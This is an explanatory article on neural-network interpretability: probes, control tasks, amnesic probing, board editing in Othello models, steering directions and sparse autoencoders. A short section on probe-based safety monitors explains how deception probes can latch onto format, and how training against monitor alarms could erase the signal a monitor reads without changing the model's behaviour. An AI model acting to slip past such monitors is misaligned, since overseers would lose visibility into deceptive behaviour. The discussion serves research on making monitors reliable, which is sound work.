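The probe can also miss useful learning. The transformer trained on Othello scored about the same as an untrained one at treating equal boards alike, and lower at telling different boards apart (0.62 versus 0.84). Yet when both learned to judge which player had more pieces, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Vafa and colleagues report, however, that better probe scores went with better performance on three new tasks of this kind across the types of network.

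### What fine-tuning can reveal

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the fine-tuned copies differ from the network that predicted the orbits. The original might compute something like a force in a form that fine-tuning on a few labels doesn't reveal, or fine-tuning might create a force calculation that was not there before. Vafa and colleagues chose this approach because people use foundation models as starting points for new tasks. Their results are therefore claims about the model, specifically about how it learns. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) goes further, citing the study as evidence that models often fail to internalise real mechanisms.

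One way to avoid fine-tuning is to check the network's internal predictions. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) did this for systems that control simulated pendulums, carts and robot arms. Such a system turns an observation into an internal state and predicts how its actions will change that state. The paper compared the predicted state with the state the system produced from the later observation. Several systems performed their tasks well even though the two states differed. One of them, TD-MPC2, did much worse on two tasks when it had to plan with its internal predictions alone.

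This comparison could detect a network whose internal model of an orbit is wrong, but it could not distinguish Kepler's method from Newton's, because both give the correct next state.

### Shorter memory and smoother coordinates

In a reply from Stanford University, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the training set-up prevented the network from learning about forces. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, its *embedding*, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as distant ones. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these embeddings explained only 86% of the coordinate's variance. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of space cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity.

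In small transformers trained on sine waves, such a map left about 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15 of the variance unexplained, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. At larger scales, more data helped less, and longer embeddings helped little.

The bins are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A network that predicts positions this accurately must represent them well somewhere, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may do so in a later layer or in a non-linear form. Even when they replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up, the network didn't learn to use forces.

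The number of past positions the network could see made the difference. Liu and colleagues looked for forces and ellipses with linear probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. The scores below are the share of variance explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

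A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the path, and the force becomes almost perfectly readable in it. When the network is given 100 positions, the ellipse becomes almost perfectly readable instead. Networks given more positions also made better long-range predictions, so someone choosing a network by its accuracy would pick the less Newtonian one. Liu argues in the blog post *kepler newton* that the geometric version is still a valid world model.

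This solution depends on all the stars in the new data having the same mass, with GM set to 1. In the original data, the star's mass varies tenfold, so two positions are enough to work out how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly the star pulls it. A network limited to two positions could not do the original task. The probes also show only that the force can be read from the network, not that the network uses it to make its predictions.

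*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that frequencies inside a different orbit model match Kepler's law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit. The law predicts a slope of −1.5 on a logarithmic plot of frequency against orbit size, and the measured slope was −1.4991. Every orbit in the data obeys this law, so any network that represents each orbit's frequency accurately will show the same slope, however it makes its predictions.

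### Training on forces directly

If a network fails to learn about forces from positions, an obvious remedy is to give it forces during training. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried this and several alternatives on transformers of about the original size. Some versions also learned to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Others used positions relative to the star, or had an extra module that works from the distances and relative motion between bodies. Some networks were trained with a *temporal loss* to predict how their internal state for a planet would change as the planet moved.

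The researchers then fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and tested it on 16 orbits. They scored the direction of the predicted force by the cosine of the angle between it and the true force, which is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

| Training | Error in predicted orbits (AU²) | Direction of force after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
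| Positions only | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Positions and forces | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Positions and angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative positions and temporal loss | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative positions and extra module | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Training on forces did not help the network learn forces later. The network that predicted orbits best was the worst of these six at learning the direction of the force, so a network can be better at predicting orbits without being better at learning forces, even when researchers build in some of the physics.

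The temporal loss produced the clearest improvement in direction. Its effect on the whole force vector, which includes the size of the force, depends on how the errors are combined. When Christou and colleagues pooled them across orbits, which gives more weight to orbits with strong forces, the network trained with the temporal loss did worse than the one trained on positions only (0.66 compared with 0.45, where predicting no force would score 1). When they averaged the 16 orbits' scores, it did much better (19.55 compared with 112.25), although both averages are far worse than predicting no force. The force results come from one training run per method. The test stars were far heavier than any in training, so planets moved at least seven times as fast as on training orbits of the same size and shape.

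Christou and colleagues also tried to read the planets' acceleration from four of the networks without fine-tuning them. With relative positions and the temporal loss, the error was 0.994, where 1 is the error from predicting no acceleration. Without the temporal loss, it was 0.987. So the network that best learned the direction of the force had no more linearly readable information about acceleration before fine-tuning, and its advantage appeared only when fine-tuning changed its weights.

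## Information a network contains but may not use

Linear probes could read the force on a planet from some of the orbit networks, but that did not show that the networks used it. In general, researchers can read a property from a network's activations even if the network does not use it.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run labelled sentences through a trained network and save the activation h at each word. A *linear probe* computes Ah + b to give each part of speech a score. Training adjusts A and b, but not the network's weights, until the right label usually gets the highest score. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

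A probe's high accuracy shows that the property it predicts can be recovered from the activations. This is a claim about the model rather than the data, but a weak one. Suppose a network copies two unrelated inputs, x1 and x2, into its first layer and then returns x1. A probe on that layer can recover x2 with 100% accuracy, even though changing x2 never changes the output.

### Why unused information survives

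A network's activations keep any information about the input that its computations do not destroy, and in language models this is nearly everything. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token in a standard transformer with smooth components. Their proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the network's weights. A function of this type is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first case, and ordinary training steps do not move the weights into the set described in the second. Two prompts can still produce the same activation if, for example, someone rounds the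 network's numbers or gives two tokens the same embedding.

In principle, then, the last activation contains every fact that anyone could work out from the prompt, such as whether it has an even number of commas. But two activations can differ very little, so the theorem does not guarantee that a simple probe will find any particular fact.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a network's activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe's accuracy may then reflect what it learned during its own training rather than what the network computed.

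### Probes that learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured this by training probes to predict meaningless labels. They used activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might have tag 17 in every sentence. Because the random tags follow no linguistic pattern, a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

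| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe improved its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe could have memorised most of the tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo arranges words by part of speech.

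Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. The paper's own probing method looked the least selective when measured with random tags, but its other tests pointed the opposite way. The objection is reasonable, because each random tag depends on the word and the activations contain the word. A control task tests the probe, not whether the network uses the information, so even a very simple and selective probe could recover the unused x2.

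### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks retain information that doesn't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes on both groups to distinguish past from present in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

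Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random embeddings, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. The method for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the probing labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained.

In one artificial task, researchers trained a network to judge whether two strings of a's and b's started with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. Training rewards correct answers, so a network with spare capacity isn't penalized for retaining information about the c.

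### Removing a property

The next step is to remove a property and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the reduced activations to BERT's final layer, which predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

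BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion, because in this version of the test its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
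| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes could find the ends of phrases fairly well, yet deleting that information did not hurt performance. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than deleting random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much performance fell after deletion. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because deleting 738 random directions was nearly as harmful.

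The experiment in the table covers only the last step, from the final activations to the word, so it does not show that BERT never uses the ends of phrases. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, deleting information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while the random control lowered it only to 57.3%. The largest loss came from deleting this information at layer 6, so BERT may use it in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last step.

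Deleting a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the property's true labels back to the network and retrained its last step. That restored accuracy for most properties, but not for grammatical relations. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a network could still use the same information in another form.

Many later studies delete only the one direction that their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). If the later layers use the second copy, the network's output stays the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network does not use y.

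Jiang found that information remained after one direction was deleted from small networks that tracked, for example, how deeply a string of brackets was nested. A new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. When Jiang repeated the deletion until linear probes failed, as in amnesic probing, information that had seemed irrelevant turned out to matter. Relative accuracy fell by 0.71 and 0.89 in two pretrained models, while deleting equally many random directions lowered it by less than 0.03.

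### Editing the board in Othello

Deleting information can show that a network needs it, but replacing it allows a more specific prediction. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) replaced information in a transformer trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained the transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves and never showed it a board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

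A probe with one hidden layer could recover the content of each board square from the network's activations with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. The difference shows that training made the board much easier to read from the activations, but not that the network used this information.

To test whether the network uses the board state that a probe can read from its activations, Li and colleagues took a game in progress and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the changed board, then let the network finish its prediction. If the changed board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N moves and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that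 no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

This is much stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the network uses the information. A random disturbance could easily spoil the predictions, but would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular other board. The results on unreachable boards also show that the network wasn't recalling a similar game from training.

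A probe's failure does not show that the information is missing from the network. Li and colleagues found that linear probes could not recover the Othello board well, and concluded that the network stored it in a non-linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes had been trained on the wrong labels. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy, while probes for "mine" (the player whose turn it is), "yours" and empty reached 99.6%. Let m be 1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m·t = 1, and a linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them.

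With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. On average, changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

The edits do not show how the network computes legal moves from the board, or whether it always uses the board to do so. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits still worked there, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them. The researchers suggest that the network may have several circuits for the same job, including simpler ones for nearly full boards. An edit can also succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive, so its success doesn't prove that the unedited network used that pathway.

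*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar board features. These results are compatible with the poor scores that Vafa and colleagues found for Othello networks on their inductive bias probe, because the edits concern how a network predicts the next move, while the probe concerns what it learns on a new task.

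### Reading and steering language models

Researchers rarely have anything as precise as a game board when they study large language models, so they often compare how well they can read a concept from a direction with how well they can *steer* the model with it. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations and check whether the output changes as intended.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for categories in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They checked whether a direction for "part of France" could identify French places, and whether replacing it with the direction for "part of Germany" in the activations for Paris made the model favour Germany over France. For categories of organisms, the directions identified the right category 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B, and 65% of the edits succeeded. In Qwen3 14B, the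 figures were 80% and 12%. The 12% success rate does not prove that Qwen does not use the categories, since it might use them along other directions.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the best directions for reading and steering to differ. In the earlier brain-recording example, with channels x1 = s + d and x2 = d, the best probe reads the signal s as x1 − x2, so its direction is (1, −1). But when s rises by 1, the channels change by (1, 0). Suppose we push the channels by a length of 1 along each direction. A later layer that uses only x1 changes by 0.71 along the probe's direction and by 1 along (1, 0), while a later layer that uses x1 − x2 changes by 1.41 along the probe's direction and by 1 along (1, 0). The better steering direction therefore depends on the later layers, which the probe doesn't examine.

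Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions in three language models, from a probe that corrects for variation within each class, like x1 − x2, to the plain difference between the class averages, like (1, 0). They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could seem better at steering just by being more disruptive. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for reading was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

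Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took a large dictionary of directions learned without labels and ranked the directions twice, by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings.

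Removing directions that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the answer reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing directions that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. Directions chosen for their influence on the answer should have more influence, so the small effect of the probe-only directions is more informative. However, the gap between these two groups was smaller when the researchers chose directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2% and 8.5%).

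Activations can also influence a network's answer when probes can barely read that answer from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of vision models that count objects, in the activations for image patches containing objects. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same patches, but the activations there no longer influenced the answer. The paper suggests that the model had already moved the count elsewhere.

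A direction found by probing sometimes steers a model well. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction for correct answers had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on questions not used to find it, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction in a model whose correctness was readable before it answered, and none changed the outputs as intended, though the evaluations were small. Researchers still have to test case by case whether a readable direction will steer a model.

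### When a monitor needs only a readable signal

If a safety monitor's probe reliably detects a dangerous request, its operator can still block the request whether or not the model relies on the same signal. Ravichander and colleagues similarly note that people can use probes to learn what information is available for some later use. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models.

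The reply works when the question is about the information and the monitor is tested on cases like those it will be used on. A probe can be more useful than the model's written answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), probes on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.989 out of 1, while 84.8% of its free-form answers were correct. Of 1,200 responses, 113 contained neither of the two possible answers. But the difference between the model's output scores for those two answers did almost as well as the probe, at 0.980. The output scores already contained the information, so an operator who could see them would have gained little from a probe.

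The reply fails when the probe has learned a coincidence. If every deceptive example in its training data has the same format, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the format. It will then miss deception in any other format, much as the X-ray networks did worse at new hospitals. Tiwari and colleagues cite evidence that highly accurate probes sometimes rely on the format of a task.

Further training could also break a monitor that reads information the model doesn't use. Suppose the model's activations store a warning signal twice, and the monitor reads the first copy while the model acts on the second. Training could erase the first copy without affecting the model's behaviour. The monitor would stop working, and no one could tell from the model's answers. Training that penalises the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm would make this more likely, because erasing the unused copy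 is an easy way to avoid the penalty.

The distinction also matters when a team uses a probe to check a repair. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing directions that mattered mainly to the probe shifted its reading by 24% but reversed only 6% of the model's answers. Removing directions that mattered to both the probe and the model shifted the reading by 5% but reversed more answers. A team that judged the two changes by the probe alone would choose the one that had less effect on the model's behaviour.

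## Sparse autoencoders: structure in the activations or in the computation

Unlike a probe, which detects one property that researchers have labelled in advance, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then find the texts in which each direction is active and give the direction a name, such as "legal terminology".

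These names can be accurate but misleading, because a direction may be convenient for describing the activations even if the model's later layers don't use it.

### Training and labelling

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has a direction instead of a neuron of its own, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and then turns z back into an approximation x̂:

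z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of z is how strongly x uses it. Researchers call a direction and its strength a *feature*. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σz

The first term is the error in the approximation. The second penalizes the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set-up in which x had 2,304 numbers, the dictionary had 73,728 directions, and about 160 of them were active at a time.

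This loss does not involve the layers after x. If someone replaced them with layers that used x in a completely different way, the same training run would produce the same SAE.

The usual way of labelling features also ignores the later layers. For each feature, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 texts that activated it most strongly and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to describe what they had in common. A separate GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. The share of correct guesses is the feature's interpretability score. A label with a perfect score correctly predicts which texts activate the feature, but the feature's effect on the model's output may be quite different from what the label suggests, or there may be no effect at all.

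### Features of the activations

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model". A feature of the activations is a pattern in the numbers a layer produces, while a feature of the model is used in the model's own computation. The post argues that methods which study each layer's activations in isolation, as SAEs do, are likely to find features of the activations.

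In one example, a model receives two inputs that always fall on a complicated curve, but processes them independently. The activations inherit the curve, so a researcher may find it and think the model uses it. The earlier network that copies x1 and x2 into its first layer and returns x1 is a simpler case. If the two inputs are always equal, an SAE can describe the activations perfectly with the single direction (1, 1). A labeller would call this direction "both inputs are on", although the network's output doesn't depend on x2. Real training data contains far more regularities than any model can use, so a complete description of the activations may be harder to find than a complete description of the model.

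In another example, an SAE's dictionary doesn't match the model's own. The activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions, and the SAE covers the curve with 500 features, each for a short segment. The model instead uses 100 directions, most of them coarser than the SAE's features, but finer on the few segments that matter for its task. The activations alone don't show which segments matter. SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer do find a set of features like the 500 in this example, which together represent each word's position in the text.

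Measurements on real models suggest that such mismatches could easily occur. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from the model Gemma-2-2B. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched a feature of the SAE trained on 500 million. The figure was 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

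Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found one likely reason why dictionaries differ. They built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and trained SAEs on them from different random starting weights. The other 80 features appeared in nearly every SAE. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

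The post's third example has four kinds of object: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately, but an SAE with four features will learn one for each combination because that gives a lower sparsity penalty. The penalty is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose each colour and each shape has a direction of length 1, colours are at right angles to shapes, and the activation for a red square is the sum of "red" and "square". Separate features for red and square each have strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "red square" feature, whose direction also has length 1, has strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both sets of features can reconstruct every object, and the combined features have the lower penalty for any positive λ.

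SAEs don't always merge features. With many colours and shapes, and several of each present at once, separate features for colour and shape would give a sparser description, and a well-tuned SAE would learn them. The model might still be using combinations of colour and shape. An SAE is trained to find the sparsest description, which may not be the one the model uses.

The remaining example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x². The output is a weighted sum of the ten, so only one direction in activation space affects it, and an SAE will probably not find that direction. The problem is clearer in a network with two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and are added to give the output, |x|. An input of 3 produces the activations (3, 0), and −3 produces (0, 3). An SAE can reconstruct these perfectly with two features, and the labels "positive numbers" and "negative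 numbers" would get perfect scores. But the output layer only adds the two neurons, so the sign that both labels describe doesn't affect the output.

In this small network, the problem is visible in the output weights. The post describes a hypothetical, more realistic layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function and heavy overlap between these groups. An SAE could produce many features that look related to some task and almost make sense, and nobody could tell from the labels that they were the wrong features.

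In the comments, an author of the post agreed that the post "is not a knockdown argument" and said this was why the title contains "may be". Other commenters thought the examples were less damaging than they looked. One pointed out that "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so a researcher could still work out how redness affects the output. The reply was that working this out from the later layers "is the whole job of a decomposition", a job the SAE was supposed to do.

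Researchers can test a feature by intervening on it and seeing whether the output changes. This would catch a feature with no effect, but it can also pass one that is only partly right. In the network that returns x1, pushing the activation along (1, 1) changes the output because it raises x1. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network checks whether both inputs are on. Changing x2 alone would reveal the mistake, but a researcher who has only the SAE's direction has no particular reason to try it.

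### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the labelling procedure on networks with random weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What is random |
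| --- | --- |
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except for the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token appears; the other weights are trained |

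Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE. To score a label, the model was shown texts with some tokens marked and asked whether the marked tokens were ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored worse relative to the trained one.

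The features suggest why. One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly mentioned written documents. A random network gives every token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a direction for "papers" even though the network has learned nothing about documents. In the control, the same word has a different vector each time, and the direction disappears. Labels can also make such features look more sophisticated than they are. A feature in another randomised network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

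Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from randomised networks, which was the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature. They calculated it as −Σ p·log p, where p is each token's share of the feature's total activation. It is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, but was generally lower in the randomised networks and did not rise. Some features of the trained network had both high entropy and a good label, meaning that they responded to many different words with something in common. In the randomised networks, labels usually got worse as the variety of words increased.

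Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. This is narrower than the claim that SAEs find the same things in trained and random networks, which would be wrong.

Heap and colleagues also offer a partial defence of SAEs. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. This gives Wx = (WD)z, with the same strengths z and new directions WD. An SAE that recovers z from this layer is correct, because the random network has preserved the structure of its input. Other simulations suggested that random networks can also add some sparse structure of their own, and Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. If the defence is right, a label such as "papers" correctly describes the random network's activations. But a trained network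 could have a "papers" feature for the same reason, so the label alone doesn't show that training produced it.

Repeating the SAE training also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, and 10% appeared in almost no other run. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score well. Stability is a useful check against features that arise by chance in SAE training, but it can't show whether the network uses a feature. For example, every run on the network that returns x1 would find the direction (1, 1).

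### Dictionaries that have learned little

Korznikov and colleagues turned the test around. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn.

Before that, they checked whether SAEs can recover features known to be there. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and produced artificial activations by adding up about 20 directions at a time. Some directions appeared often and others very rarely, as in real models. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

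The gap was even larger when every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK, another type of SAE, had a close match for only 3 of them but still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore approximate the activations fairly well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues used activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

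The soft-frozen version's labels scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE's. The table gives three other results for BatchTopK. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language. Causal editing tests whether swapping features can change one fact without changing another, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

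| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The most striking near-matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, but training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a direction that training chooses, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can align with a concept almost thirty times as strongly as a random one typically does. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any direction being able to reach a given concept exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but partial alignment is still possible and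 may be enough for a good score.

The strictly frozen versions are better evidence about random directions, and they did clearly worse at causal editing. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and types of SAE, the ordinary SAE was significantly better than a restricted one at causal editing in 20 and at probing in 21. The editing test also favors any large dictionary, because training selects which features to exchange. A well-chosen combination of many poor features may produce the right edit even if none of them matches its label. At a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely distinguished them.

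Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that developers of new SAEs run the same baselines, because beating those baselines by a large margin would be better evidence of learned features than a high score alone.

### Labelling features by their effects

Some SAE features do affect what a model does. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from an SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations, passed the result to the rest of the model, and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing stable features worsened predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. GPT-2's later layers therefore depend on information that the stable features carry. Part of the difference may arise because stable features reach higher strengths, so removing one can change the activation more.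 The test also doesn't show whether each feature's label correctly describes its effect.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They scored features on both and found that few scored highly on both. Amplifying the feature that is most active on texts about dogs will therefore often fail to make the model write about dogs. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, steering worked two to three times better and became competitive with methods that use labelled data.

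One remedy is to describe features by their effect on the output. In the network that computes |x|, increasing either feature by 1 increases the output by 1, so the label "makes the output larger" would describe both. The labels based on inputs, "positive numbers" and "negative numbers", specify when each feature is active. Together, the two kinds of label correctly describe a network that treats the two signs alike. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested two output-based methods on language models. Combining them with ordinary labelling consistently gave the best results, both for predicting which inputs activate a feature and for predicting how it affects the output.

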